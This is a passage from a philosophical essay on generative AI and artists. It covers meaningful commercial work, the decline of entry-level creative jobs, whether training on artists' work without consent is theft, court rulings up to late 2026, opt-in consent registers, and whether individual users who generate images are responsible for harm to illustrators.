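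A session musician, whom producers hire to play on other people's recordings, has a better case. On a jingle for a furniture shop, the advertising agency decides the words and tune, so the musician expresses nothing personal. But playing an unfamiliar part perfectly on the second take requires great skill, and musicians recording together in a studio enjoy the kind of company that Gheaus and Herzog count among the goods of work. The work can therefore mean a lot to the musician even if the jingle is trivial, and Dean accepts that some commercial work is deeply rewarding.

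### How beginners learn

Dull commissions have also helped train people. LSI's *AI and the crisis of entry-level jobs* (2025) describes a junior post as a bargain in which the employer gets reliable routine work and the newcomer gets feedback, experience and credibility. Suppose a trainee designer costs an agency £28,000 a year and produces simple layouts worth £20,000, so the training costs the agency £8,000. If software now makes most of the layouts and the trainee's work is worth only £5,000, that cost rises to £23,000, and a rival can still hire the designer away afterwards. Every agency would then prefer to hire people trained elsewhere.

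The share of British advertising agencies that had employed graduate trainees in the previous year fell from 56% to 43.4%, according to Creative Bloq's *Are junior creative roles really disappearing?* (2026). Only 13 of 100 job listings in the creative industries were for beginners. About a million British people aged 16 to 24 were out of work at the time, so AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But agencies will still need people who can tell when an AI-generated advertisement is embarrassing, and Creative Bloq's *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost* (2026) raises the problem of where they will learn this if junior posts disappear.

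The IPA, the British advertising trade body, is more optimistic. Its *Supercharging young talent in the AI age* suggests that AI can compress years of learning into months. That may be true of trying out ideas, since a beginner can now test twenty designs in an afternoon. It is less likely to be true of what people learn from coworkers. The programmers in the survey by Mali and colleagues said they talked through problems with other people less when they used AI. The IPA also reports that junior staff are the least likely to use generative AI regularly.

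One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that younger artists were "giving up because they don't see a future in art". According to It's Nice That's *Welcome to the entry-level void* (2025), others take unpaid work to start their careers, which is much easier for people whose parents can support them.

The loss of training is a strong argument for helping beginners, for example with paid apprenticeships, but a weak one for buying stock pictures from an illustrator who finished training thirty years ago. It applies equally to programming graduates who cannot find a first job.

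### Amateurs and audiences

If making art is valuable in itself, it should also be valuable when unskilled people do it. Current Affairs' *Will AI Enable New Musical Creativity or Undermine Musicians?* describes a 27-track album that its writer made with Suno, having only ever played the accordion, badly, at school. One song is about a traumatised soldier who opens an amusement park and sees skeletons on all the rides. The writer rewrote many of the lyrics, rearranged the music and was surprised by how personal the songs felt. Klenk likewise thinks generative AI may let people who lack certain skills take part in creative work.

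The album probably took no work from musicians, because the amateur who made it was unlikely to hire a band. But the same person also made a radio jingle for a favourite coffee shop, and concluded that people who produce jingles for a living will probably struggle. Anyone who believes creative activity has special value has to count the amateur's new pleasure as well as the professional's loss.

Critics can answer that editing generated songs is a poor substitute for learning an instrument. Klenk mentions a useful distinction between the value of making something and the value of the thing made. The writer got an album and some of the pleasure of making it, but none of the skill that a session musician gains from years of practice. But most people who love music were never going to practise for years, and without generative AI they would have made no songs.

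Listeners and readers have their own interest in who makes art. For many people, a love song loses something if nobody was in love, but hardly anyone feels this way about a jingle. One artist surveyed by Jiang and colleagues said that the spread of AI pictures had brought in more customers for handmade work, while another complained that part of the public did not seem to care. Some of the queer artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) wanted labels on AI-generated images. Labels would help people who care about human work find it and leave everyone else free to choose the cheaper picture. They might also help honest artists, at least one of whom now records how they make each piece as proof against false accusations of using AI.

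Labels would not help people find human work if less of it were made, which could happen if novelists lose the copywriting jobs that support them. The public therefore has a reason to care about dull commercial jobs, even if nobody values the brochures themselves.

### Artists, carpenters and nurses

Dean writes that AI emptying artists' studios is very different from machines replacing farm labourers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the American educator Booker T. Washington, who took the opposite view: "there is as much dignity in tilling a field as in writing a poem".

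Washington's view is easier to defend if the comparison is with commercial art. A carpenter who builds a table to order uses a difficult skill, sees the result and hears the customer's thanks, which is more than a stock illustrator can expect. Yet few people think buying a factory-made table is wrong. Witiko makes a similar claim for programming, citing Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*, and argues that code can be beautiful without being useful.

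Nursing is an even harder case for anyone who ranks artists first. The philosophical paper *Good Work* argues that doing something good for other people is central to what makes work good. If so, a night nurse has better work than most illustrators, and would lose more than they do if a machine took it over. That is unlikely to happen soon, because tasks that depend on personal contact are among those least exposed to AI, according to Ranjit and colleagues, but this doesn't weaken the nurse's claim.

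Defenders of art can reply that people may learn what another person's life is like from a novel or a song, but not from a table. This is a good reason to value novels and songs, but it doesn't give stock illustrators a stronger claim than other workers, because a stock picture of four smiling people reveals no more about anyone's life than a table does.

The value of meaningful work also doesn't put artists ahead of other low-paid workers. A cleaner who works alone at night, learns nothing new and gets no thanks is worse off than an illustrator on the same pay. Gheaus and Herzog think their approach matters most for people who would find it hardest to leave a bad job, such as those with few qualifications or poor health. A government that followed their view might therefore try to improve the cleaner's job first.

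### Paid jobs or the chance to make art

Gheaus and Herzog argue that it is unjust to shut people out of goods that most people want and money cannot buy. They say everyone should have a fair chance of finding these goods in paid work, as long as most adults have to spend their days doing it. They accept that this argument would be weaker if working hours were much shorter or if everyone received a basic income, paid whether or not they work, because people could then paint or write in their own time. Even without such changes, their argument does not imply that anyone has a right to be an illustrator. They note that some kinds of good work will always be scarce because too few customers want the product.

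Other philosophers doubt that meaningful work deserves special treatment. Arneson (1998), in *Work, philosophy of*, describes the view that self-expression is only one benefit of work, along with good pay and friendly company, and need not come first. Arneson had earlier objected that a state which promotes meaningful work unfairly favours people who care about it over people who want other things. Gheaus and Herzog reply that labour markets already favour people who mainly want money, and add that Arneson has since dropped the objection.

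A basic income would give an illustrator time to draw, but not clients who need the drawings, and many people want their work to be useful to someone. Hiring an illustrator out of kindness only partly solves this. If a generated picture would have done just as well, the illustrator gets the fee and the practice but knows the job was a favour. Someone who wants to support meaningful work would do better to commission a mural and let the illustrator choose the subject than to pay for a generic stock illustration.

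## Consent to the use of artists' work as training data

Illustrators with plenty of well-paid, satisfying work may still object to generative AI because developers trained it on their pictures without asking. Matthew Butterick, a typographer, programmer and lawyer who represents people suing AI companies, calls the unlawful use of existing work the core of the complaint. Butterick writes that every wave of technology ends some jobs, and that artists are used to competition but expect their competitors to obey the law.

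### What artists mean by theft

Crabapple and Katz's open letter called AI training "the greatest art heist in history". In *AI Art is Theft*, Goetze points out that this can't be literally true, because the artists still have their files. But artists could mean several other things by "theft".

One is the theft of a copy. Computer scientists led by Nicholas Carlini showed that some prompts make an image generator produce essentially a low-resolution duplicate of a picture in its training data. A user who published the result would be passing off someone else's picture as their own, perhaps without knowing it. Such cases are uncommon, so Goetze does not rest the argument on them. But they count against Andy Masley's claim in *A defense of AI art* that generators pick up patterns and do not memorise pictures. Abram Demski, in the LessWrong essay *Some Thoughts on AI Art*, admits to once assuming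 much the same. A model is far too small to store all its training pictures, but it can store some.

Artists also complain that AI steals their style. Soon after Stable Diffusion came out, users found that adding the name of a Polish artist, Greg Rutkowski, to their prompts gave them better fantasy scenes. Stability AI disabled this only after Rutkowski objected in public. Demski thinks such imitation hurts the particular artist in ways that AI art in general does not, because swindlers can pose as the artist online and companies can sell products in the style without hiring its inventor. But a developer could pay human imitators to draw in Rutkowski's style and train only on their drawings. Rutkowski might then lose just as many commissions, even though the developer used none of his pictures.

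Other artists say that developers have stolen their market. Winning customers from a competitor isn't ordinarily called stealing, but the complaint is more serious when the product was built out of that competitor's own work. The Prindle Institute (2025), an American ethics centre, suggests that the problem here is more often free riding than stealing. A free rider enjoys something that other people paid for without contributing, like someone who watches the village fireworks without donating. That person does the village little harm, whereas developers use artists' work to compete with those artists.

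Goetze thinks the central accusation against AI developers is that they steal artists' labour. One digital artist compared training data to wheat. Bakers normally buy wheat from farmers, but AI developers have built robots that harvest the farmers' fields without permission and deliver the grain to the bakers. Defenders of AI then ask why anyone is angry, since the bread is the same. The accusation differs from Marx's complaint that employers pay workers less than their labour is worth, because the artists never worked for the developers.

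### The labour argument in numbered premises

Goetze's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People own their own labour.
2. Someone who puts that labour into materials anyone may use, such as words, ideas and techniques, owns the resulting work.
3. It is wrong to use what someone else owns without their consent, unless an accepted custom already allows that use.
4. Custom allows people to learn from published art, but no custom allowed companies to copy billions of works to train software.
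5. Developers did so without asking the artists.
6. So developers wrongly took the artists' labour.

The first two premises come from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. He thought that people mix their labour with the unclaimed natural materials they work on, and so come to own the product. Denis Diderot later argued that an author's claim is stronger than a farmer's, because nothing belongs to people more completely than their own thoughts.

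Philosophers have long disputed Locke's account. Robert Nozick observed that someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea loses the juice and doesn't gain the sea. Others think Locke wanted to reward people for the pain of working, so an artist who enjoys drawing would not own the drawings. Goetze replies that some people enjoy hard physical work too, and nobody doubts that they own what they make. The US Supreme Court has also ruled that hard work alone doesn't create a copyright, but Goetze's argument is moral, not legal.

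Most people will agree that an illustrator owns an original drawing, so the third and fourth premises matter more. Owning something does not give control over every use of it. A homeowner, for example, can't stop a passer-by from sketching the house. An art historian may measure the colours in ten thousand published paintings and print the averages without asking the painters. Training resembles that kind of study more than theft.

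Goetze cites Kai Spiekermann and colleagues, who argue that people normally may not take information from others without permission. For example, it would be wrong to secretly copy someone's notes, even if the copier did a lot of good with them. But notes are private, whereas the artists published their pictures. A critic of AI therefore has to explain why publishing a picture permits the historian's study of it but not the developer's. The most obvious difference is that the historian's averages don't compete with the painters' work. If that is the reason, the critic objects to the purpose of the training as well as the lack of permission.

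### Human artists also learn without asking

Masley imagines seeing three paintings of trees at an exhibition and then painting a new tree, with the branches of one, the colours of another and the thick trunk of the third. Nobody would call this plagiarism, though it would be plagiarism to repaint one of the three with a few falling leaves added. Masley thinks a generator normally combines influences as in the first example, and that anyone who calls training theft must therefore call the new tree painting theft too.

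Demski replies that human learning and AI training differ in ways that could justify different rules. A person can see and paint only so many pictures. Looking at the nearly five billion in the LAION-5B dataset, at one a second, day and night, would take about 158 years. A trained generator can supply a whole market cheaply. Most artists also try to avoid taking each other's ideas, even where the law allows it, while developers largely train their models to match existing work as closely as possible.

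Demski adds that a neural network needs far more examples than a person does, which suggests that it learns something shallow from each one and that this might be closer to plagiarism. The opposite conclusion seems at least as reasonable, because if a model takes very little from each picture, each artist is owed very little. One of Masley's readers, who sells copyrighted work for a living, guesses that this work might make up a ten-millionth of a model's training data, and minds piracy much more than AI training.

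Arguments about what generators cannot do also go out of date. The artists who sued Stability AI said, for example, that a person could easily draw a dog in a baseball cap eating ice cream but the software could not. A commenter on Demski's essay soon pointed to a newer model's picture of a corgi in a doghouse made of sushi.

A better reply to Masley is that owners can permit some people or uses and refuse others, however either kind of learning works. People who watch a play will remember some of the lines, but the theatre may still forbid them to film it. Forbidding them to remember it would interfere with their minds, whereas a ban on cameras burdens them very little. An illustrator can welcome people who learn from a picture and still refuse to let a company copy it for training. Calling both processes "learning" obscures this difference, and the comparison with human artists might seem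 less natural if engineers called training "encoding".

Theatres put up signs about cameras, but few artists attached conditions to the pictures they posted before 2022. Goetze argues that custom implied conditions even where artists stated none. People tell Facebook where they went to school so that old friends can find them, and may reasonably resent it when the company uses that information to choose advertisements. Similarly, artists posted their work partly to inspire other artists, and most had no idea that anyone was collecting it to train software.

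The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued to Demski that nobody had called training on artists' work without consent unethical beforehand, so artists seemed to be inventing a rule because they were losing jobs. Demski, however, recalls planning such a project as a graduate student around 2014, and would have expected to ask the artists or use out-of-copyright pictures, much as academics ask before reprinting someone else's diagram. Demski accepts that hindsight may have influenced this memory.

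The argument from custom is also weaker for new work. An artist who posts a picture in 2026 knows that developers may copy it, so the artist can no longer say that the use was unforeseeable. Knowing about the risk is still not consent, just as people who walk through a crowded station do not consent to having their pockets picked.

Masley warns that a right to refuse training would drastically expand copyright, and compares it to making every visitor to a website promise not to paint anything inspired by what they saw there. That conclusion follows only if the law has to treat people and software alike. A law could require companies to get permission before copying pictures in bulk and put no new restrictions on visitors. Developers have to copy pictures before they can train a model on them, while people can view an exhibition without copying anything.

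### Whether artists lose anything

Masley compares online piracy to conjuring up an identical copy of a shop's DVD and leaving the original on the shelf. Taking the DVD would leave the shop with one fewer to sell. Copying it doesn't, but the people who made and sold the film lose their payment, so Masley opposes piracy. An artist whose picture helped train a generator usually hasn't lost a payment, because nobody was going to pay to look at the picture.

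The artist may have lost the fee for a training licence. Music companies now sell such licences, so this loss is no longer hypothetical. But developers owe the fee only if they need permission to train on the work. Whether they need permission is the point in dispute, and an artist can't prove that they do just by pointing to the unpaid fee.

Goetze answers that theft need not leave the victim with less. Suppose a neighbour takes someone's car at night and returns it before breakfast with a full tank. The owner has lost nothing but can still complain that the neighbour should have asked. For Goetze, the wrong is using people for one's own purposes without regard for what they want. The artist Karla Ortiz said of the pictures developers had used, "It feels like my identity."

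This explains why a harmless use can still be wrong, but not how wrong it is. Taking one picture among billions seems a smaller offence than taking the car, because the artist could still use the picture. Goetze thinks the scale makes the offence worse, because developers ignored the wishes of artists as a group, and people's self-respect depends partly on how others treat them.

Several commenters on Demski's essay rejected its starting point, arguing that copyright exists to give the public more art and that artists' incomes are only a means to that end. One concluded that art made without human effort is a complete win for society, and that the job losses will be unfortunate but brief. Another objected that making art is one of the most general human abilities, and that this matters even if most people only want to look at the results.

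If copyright is only a means to more art, artists should control the use of their work in training only where that control leads to more or better work. Paying artists now for old pictures does not affect whether those pictures were made, but unrestricted training may discourage artists from publishing new ones. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) reports that some creators have already started taking work offline or putting it behind paywalls. If artists publish less, the public will see less art and developers will have less to train on.

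Goetze also argues from fairness, using John Rawls's principle that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. Image generators take opportunities from artists, many of whom were already badly off, and enrich large technology companies. Goetze thinks this would remain unjust even if developers paid royalties, because artists still couldn't compete with software that works so fast. The argument is very close to the income reading of "punching down", and it would apply even if every artist had consented to the use of their work.

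### What valid consent would require

Adobe trained its image generator on the pictures in its stock library, Adobe Stock. Willison (2023) quotes a contributor who began uploading around 2012, when "no one was thinking about AI", and was indignant to hear Adobe call the result ethical. Adobe could point to the licence contributors had accepted when they joined.

Consent is valid only if people understand roughly what they are agreeing to and are free to refuse. Contributors in 2012 agreed to some uses they could not predict, since a stock photographer never knows which advertisement a picture will appear in. But they expected each use to bring in a fee, and no advertisement could produce new stock pictures to compete with theirs. Training was a different kind of use, so a general licence is weak evidence that they accepted it. A contributor who found out afterwards could remove the pictures,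 but would lose the monthly income, and the removal would not change the trained model.

Under an opt-in rule, a developer may train on a work only if the artist agrees. Under an opt-out rule, the developer may train on it unless the artist objects, so an artist who has never heard of the rule counts as consenting.

Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony AI, argue that opt-out fails in practice. The usual method is a file called robots.txt, in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone. Engineers proposed it in 1994 as a guideline, and some programs ignore it or pretend to be programs with fewer restrictions. Researchers found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or "do not scrape" notices in one large collection of training data. An illustrator can't edit the robots.txt file on Instagram, or on the website of a fan who has reposted a drawing.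 Someone whose pictures appear on 50 websites, and who wants to refuse 20 developers, might have to make 1,000 separate requests. These requests wouldn't remove a picture's influence from a model already trained on it.

Opt-in has drawbacks too. If getting permission took one minute for each picture in LAION-5B, it would take about 42,000 people working full-time for a year. Developers would instead license large collections from picture agencies and record companies, which own rights in bulk. Small developers might be unable to afford them, and artists outside the collections would receive nothing.

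In April 2026, Hutiri and colleagues proposed a register where artists would enter their conditions. Software would check each user's request against the register before generating anything. An artist could allow some uses and forbid others, set a time limit, or withdraw permission later. Anyone not in the register would count as having refused.

They illustrate this with the singer Grimes, who has let people use a synthetic version of her voice on certain terms. If a user asks for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice, the software refuses and suggests a different request, because Grimes allows the voice only with the user's own original material. It would refuse anyway, because the song's owners have not registered it.

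The system suits famous musicians better than ordinary illustrators because it checks requests that name an artist or a work. A café owner who asks for "a cheerful watercolour of a teapot" names neither, but the resulting picture may depend on thousands of watercolours whose painters cannot refuse at that stage. Those painters would still need a say over the training itself, and Hutiri and colleagues accept that this choice remains all or nothing. Hutiri and colleagues also admit that well-known artists would probably gain most, and that consent would not stop AI from taking artists' customers.

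### The law in late 2026

American courts have not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission (Williams, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, November 2026). The main question is whether training counts as fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market.

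Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, but suggested that other authors might win with better evidence. Both decisions were tied to the facts of each case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026).

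Anthropic settled the rest of its case for $1.5 billion, which Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, calls a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. But the settlement penalised Anthropic for obtaining pirated copies of roughly half a million books. It did not establish that authors must agree to training, and it gave Anthropic no licence for the future. Under the judge's reasoning, Anthropic could have bought a second-hand copy of each book, scanned it and trained on it without paying the author.

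In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search engine with the help of summaries from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. The court rejected Ross's fair use defence. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Ross's users never saw the 2,243 summaries at issue. The court looked at what the training was for and found that Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. Ross could have written its training questions from public court opinions, but the summaries were quicker, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

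In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, a commentary for the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) considers the reasoning a threat to generative AI companies. If a court asked the same question about an image generator, it might find that the developer had used illustrations to make a substitute for illustrators. But Ross's software didn't generate new text, and the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI. Lawyers expect the reasoning to be tested in the pending lawsuits almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

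The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for automated analysis, unless the owners opt out by expressly reserving their rights. For online works, they must do this in a form that software can read. Lawyers disagree about how far the directive covers generative AI, which few people had in mind in 2019. Demski similarly argues that legislators wrote copyright law in general for a world without such software, so a legal victory for developers would not show that artists have no moral complaint.

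### Programmers' code and open-source licences

Developers trained coding assistants on programmers' work in much the same way. Goetze counts computer programs as creative work and concludes that if image generators are theft, so is GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot.

Many programmers had already given broad permission by publishing their code under open-source licences, which let anyone copy, change and reuse it for any purpose, including commercial ones. These programmers did not foresee coding agents, just as Adobe's contributors did not foresee image generators, but they deliberately chose terms broad enough for uses nobody had thought of, and they did not expect a fee for each use. They therefore have a weaker complaint about training than an illustrator who simply posted a drawing.

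Most of these licences set conditions. The MIT licence requires people who redistribute the code to keep the author's copyright notice. The GNU General Public License also requires anyone who distributes a modified program to release its source code on the same terms. An assistant that reproduces a long passage without the notice may put its user in breach of the licence. It is much less clear that the conditions apply when the assistant has only learned common patterns from the code. Programmers who object to this could fairly say that they offered their code in exchange for credit, or for other people sharing theirs, and received neither.

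Code posted online without a licence is in the same position as an illustrator's drawing posted without one. An illustrator can also release pictures under a Creative Commons licence, and some of these allow commercial reuse. A programmer's consent therefore depends on the terms they chose, and it would be wrong to assume that all programmers have agreed to training and all artists have refused.

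### One model with consent and one without

Suppose a company wants to train a generator on the work of 10,000 of a country's 20,000 illustrators. It explains exactly what it is building, offers £2,000 to each illustrator who agrees, and uses no work from those who refuse. Soon 10,000 have agreed. The generator then costs every illustrator in the country £3,000 a year in lost commissions.

After a year, the illustrators who signed are £1,000 worse off and those who refused are £3,000 worse off. Signing still made sense for each illustrator, because the company would have found somebody else and refusing would have saved no commissions. They could have protected themselves only by refusing together. The company used no picture without permission, so nobody can complain of a lack of consent. But the illustrators have lost as much work as they would have to a generator trained on stolen pictures,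 and if they were already poor, the "punching down" objection is just as strong. Payment for training data would have to be much larger to change that, and who should receive it is a separate question.

Suppose a charity copies millions of illustrations without asking and uses them to train a model that only describes pictures to blind people. This is close to the technology's first use, which Goetze notes was writing image descriptions automatically. If nobody was paying for these descriptions before, no illustrator or writer loses work, and nobody saves money at a poorer person's expense. On the labour argument, the charity has still wronged every artist in the collection, rich or poor.

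Many people will think the charity did little or nothing wrong. A cartoonist who comments online as Ampersand would probably agree. In *Two Quick Thoughts On AI Art and Artists*, Ampersand says that most people in comics learn from other cartoonists' work. The cartoonist has never objected to art that remixes other art, and would not mind image generators if people only played with them. Ampersand objects to the economics. Artists who have learned from each other still need hours or weeks to make a picture, so they compete on equal terms, while software trained on their pictures finishes in seconds and leaves less work for all of them. Ampersand does not feel personally threatened, but worries about young illustrators whose first jobs are going to AI.

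The best-known image generators were trained on pictures used without permission and now compete with the people who made those pictures, so critics have rarely needed to say whether they object more to the unauthorized use or to the competition. The difference matters to a programmer who wants to avoid doing wrong. If users share the developer's guilt, switching to a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures would remove their share. The switch would satisfy Butterick but leave Ampersand's objection unchanged.

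## When one person's use of AI images or music does harm

Illustrators lose work when thousands of customers switch to image generators, but any one of those customers can point out that their own switch makes no noticeable difference to the trade. Many users can also say that they would otherwise have had no picture, in which case no illustrator lost a fee.

### "I would never have paid an artist"

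In April 2025, members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people working out how to do the most good with their time and money, debated the question *Should EA avoid using AI art for non-research purposes?* An announcement on the site had ended with a cute AI-generated picture of a character called Bulby. One member thought that people would lose very little by giving up such pictures, and that using them might do real harm.

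Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, disagreed completely. Nanda wrote that without AI, most people would have used "zero or free art rather than paying a human artist", so one more generated picture does almost no harm. Another member liked turning photographs of a cat into drawings in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, and saw a 0% chance of ever paying an artist for one. Econlib's *The future of art with AI* explains this as an ordinary effect of lower prices. When pictures become cheap, people start using them for things that were never worth paying for, such as a joke in a blog post. The article accepts that AI will also take over some work that artists used to be paid for.

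The best example in the debate came from Uganda. One member's wife made 20 large, realistic AI images for training sessions before a conflict mediation. They showed land disputes, violence between people and the emotions those involved might have felt. She could not have afforded to commission them and would never have considered it. If she had refused to use AI, no illustrator would have earned anything, and the participants would have had no pictures. Nearly all the participants thought the people in the images were real. That may be a reason to label such pictures, but it has nothing to do with artists' pay.

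People who say they would never have paid an artist have an obvious interest in believing it, so their past behaviour is better evidence. A player who commissioned a portrait of every game character until 2022, and none since, has probably cost somebody money. The alternative to AI may also be an image library instead of an illustrator. Another member of the Forum thought AI pictures were replacing these libraries, because the paid ones cost more than AI and the free ones are less useful. In that case a photographer loses a small licence fee.

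An AI image can harm artists indirectly even when it doesn't replace a commission. In *Reflective Equilibrium in a Turbulent Lake* (2022), Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, predicted that blogs that could never afford illustrations would fill up with AI-generated images and might compete better with magazines. If readers switch from a magazine that pays illustrators to a blog that doesn't, the illustrators may lose work even though the blogger would never have hired them.

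### Estimating the effect of one picture

Few people know for certain what they would have done without AI, so the harm from one person's use can be estimated as an expected loss, which is the size of a possible loss multiplied by the chance that it happens. If there is a 5% chance that a blogger would otherwise have commissioned a $300 header, using a generator causes illustrators an expected loss of $15. If 1,000 bloggers are in the same position, illustrators lose about 50 commissions worth $15,000 in total, an average of $15 per blogger.

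This is also the best answer to the complaint that many small choices together destroy a market. They can, but each user is responsible for only a share of the damage. That share may be larger than the lost fee. If illustrators typically give up the trade after losing 20 commissions, each lost commission has about a 1 in 20 chance of being the one that makes an illustrator quit. The blogger would then have roughly a 1 in 400 chance of ending someone's career.

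The loss also matters more if the illustrator is poor. On the logarithmic measure, $15 means as much to an illustrator on $30,000 as $65 does to a programmer on $130,000. The programmer's expected saving is only $15, so using the generator does more good than harm only if having the picture is worth about another $50 to the programmer.

The 5% is an estimate of what the blogger would do, and the blogger can change it. Giving up the generator out of concern for illustrators does not help any illustrator if the person then uses a free photograph.

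Philosophers developed this kind of reasoning in arguments about meat. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, asks how buying one chicken can be wrong if it doesn't change the number of chickens on farms. Suppose a butcher orders another 100 chickens each time 100 are sold. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 100 triggers an order for 100 more. A customer who doesn't know whether theirs is that purchase should expect it to add one chicken to the butcher's orders on average.

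*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) shows that this doesn't always work. In its example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if he sold over 18,000. One extra customer has almost no chance of being number 18,001, so the expected effect of buying a T-shirt is close to zero. Budolfson thinks that waste and spare stock in the food industry similarly protect chicken farmers from small changes in demand.

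In *Counting Your Chickens*, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) reply that farms clearly respond to large changes in demand. They cite an estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farmers would raise about 760,000 more. The million purchases cannot all have a negligible effect if their total effect is that large. A shopper with no special knowledge of the supply chain should therefore assume that each purchase has about the same effect, roughly 0.76 of an additional chicken raised.

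The effect of a single purchase is much simpler to trace for commissions than for chickens. An illustrator draws to order and holds no unsold stock, so a client who cancels a $300 job removes $300 of work. The illustrator may then win back part of the money by offering someone else a lower price, much as cheaper chicken attracts other buyers. Budolfson's doubts apply better to a user's payments to an AI company, which has already built its product for millions of people.

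### Setting an example

A user may also influence other people to use AI. *Why I don't use generative AI* (2026), a blog post by a programmer in academia, describes feeling pressure to use language models just because so many colleagues said they found them useful. The programmer doesn't want to add to this "mass effect". Someone who uses AI carefully cannot be sure that the people they influence will do the same, and disclosing the use can look like an endorsement.

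Suppose 5,000 people see an AI-generated header, and it leads one in 1,000 of them to generate a picture instead of paying an illustrator $300 for one. Illustrators would lose $1,500, a hundred times the $15 expected loss from the header itself. If it leads only one in 100,000 to do so, the expected additional loss is $15. Nobody seems to have measured the actual rate. It is probably low now, because most readers have already seen many AI-generated pictures and one more is unlikely to change their habits.

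An influential person can also discourage the use of AI art. A volunteer moderator of an online forum for the video game Balatro said that AI art was allowed there, and someone complained that they would not have bought the game if they had known its creator approved. The creator replied that AI art does "real harm to artists of all kinds" and removed the moderator. With thousands of fans, a popular game's creator can have far more influence over what people consider acceptable than someone who makes a portrait for four friends.

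Nanda thinks a community should have strong reasons before it discourages something so ordinary. That is sensible advice about rules for everybody, but it doesn't rebut the programmer's objection, because the programmer can refuse to set an example without asking anyone else to stop.

### Bowman's rules

In *Against Vibes Part 2* (2026), William Bowman, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, complains that people argue about the ethics of generative models without saying what they think makes an action wrong, so he begins with his own rules. Under these rules, people must not cause harm when they have a harmless alternative. They have no duty to cause pleasure, and no amount of pleasure can justify a harm. Nobody can weigh one harm against another, so if every option causes harm, none is unethical. People are responsible only for consequences they could reasonably foresee.

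Bowman then rejects most of the usual arguments against these rules, including the one about jobs. One person's use of a generative model probably puts nobody out of work, and losing a job isn't always harmful. Managers decide whether to lay people off, and employers may blame AI for layoffs they wanted anyway.

These points are stronger for salaried jobs than for freelance work. One customer's choice almost never causes a layoff, but it can easily lose an illustrator a commission. In that case, the customer made the decision, so there is also no manager to blame.

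Bowman does accept the argument that AI companies are taking power from workers, giving it to the owners of capital, and using it to do harm. Bowman concludes that people must not help the industry gain power, but that merely using a model may not help it. Investors and lenders provide most of the industry's money, and many subscriptions seem to cost the companies more than they bring in. In Bowman's view, praising the products uncritically or helping to install them everywhere strengthens the companies more than paying for a subscription does.

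A subscription can matter even if the company loses money on it, because investors want evidence that customers will pay. *Why I don't use generative AI*, which takes up Bowman's argument about power, says that free use can matter too, because companies probably track how much people use their models and treat that as a sign of demand. Bowman later added a note calling this argument "pretty compelling". Bowman mostly refuses to pay, having spent $10 on experiments, but uses some commercial models for free through the university and doesn't object to models that run on a person's own computer.

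Bowman's refusal to weigh harms makes the rules hard to apply to an AI-generated blog header. If a 5% chance of costing an illustrator $300 counts as a foreseeable harm, the header is wrong however useful it is, and if the chance is too small to count, the header is fine. The rules don't specify how large the chance must be, and a rise from 4% to 6% shouldn't make an innocent blogger guilty. The rules do work for a client who could easily pay an illustrator and knows that one will lose the job.

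### Complicity in how developers made the software

A user may be complicit in what developers did, even if the picture costs no artist a fee. That depends on whether developers were wrong to train on artists' work without permission.

Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, adopts a definition by the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, under which people are complicit if they voluntarily do something that contributes to another's wrongdoing and know, or ought to know, that it does. In one of Katz's examples, Aisha considers buying a dress from Bob, a small trader who admits that enslaved children made it and who would notice the lost sale if she didn't buy it. In another, Carla considers buying a similar dress from Big Box, a huge chain that wouldn't notice losing her sale, since it sells a million of the dresses a year and would stop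 only if sales fell below ten thousand.

Katz argues that Carla would be complicit too, because an act can contribute to a result without changing it. If a proposal needs three votes and gets four, each voter helped to pass it, even though it would have passed with one fewer vote. However, Carla's contribution is tiny. Katz concludes that complicity gives consumers a reason not to buy, but that this reason does not usually make a purchase wrong, all things considered.

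Someone who pays for an image generator is in much the same position as Carla if training the generator was wrong and they know, or have good reason to suspect, that it was. Wacom, which makes drawing tablets for artists, used AI-generated pictures from Adobe Stock without realising what they were, according to Everything Is Remix's *When is it okay to use AI art?* Wacom might have been expected to check, since it sells to artists, but it is less blameworthy than a company that used such pictures knowingly.

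A person who downloads a free model and runs it at home pays the developer nothing but may still benefit from a wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism* describes a hypothetical restaurant whose owner holds a talented chef captive, burns all the customers' money and would serve the same meals if nobody came. Eating there seems wrong even though it changes nothing. But benefiting from a wrong is not always wrong. Nobody thinks the couple in another of the encyclopedia's cases should separate, though they met in a support group after a terrorist bomb injured them both and are now happier than they were before.

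Using a free model seems to fall between the two cases. The developer copied the pictures in the past and is not holding anyone captive while the user types. But unlike the couple, who did not choose the bomb, the user chose to take advantage of the copying.

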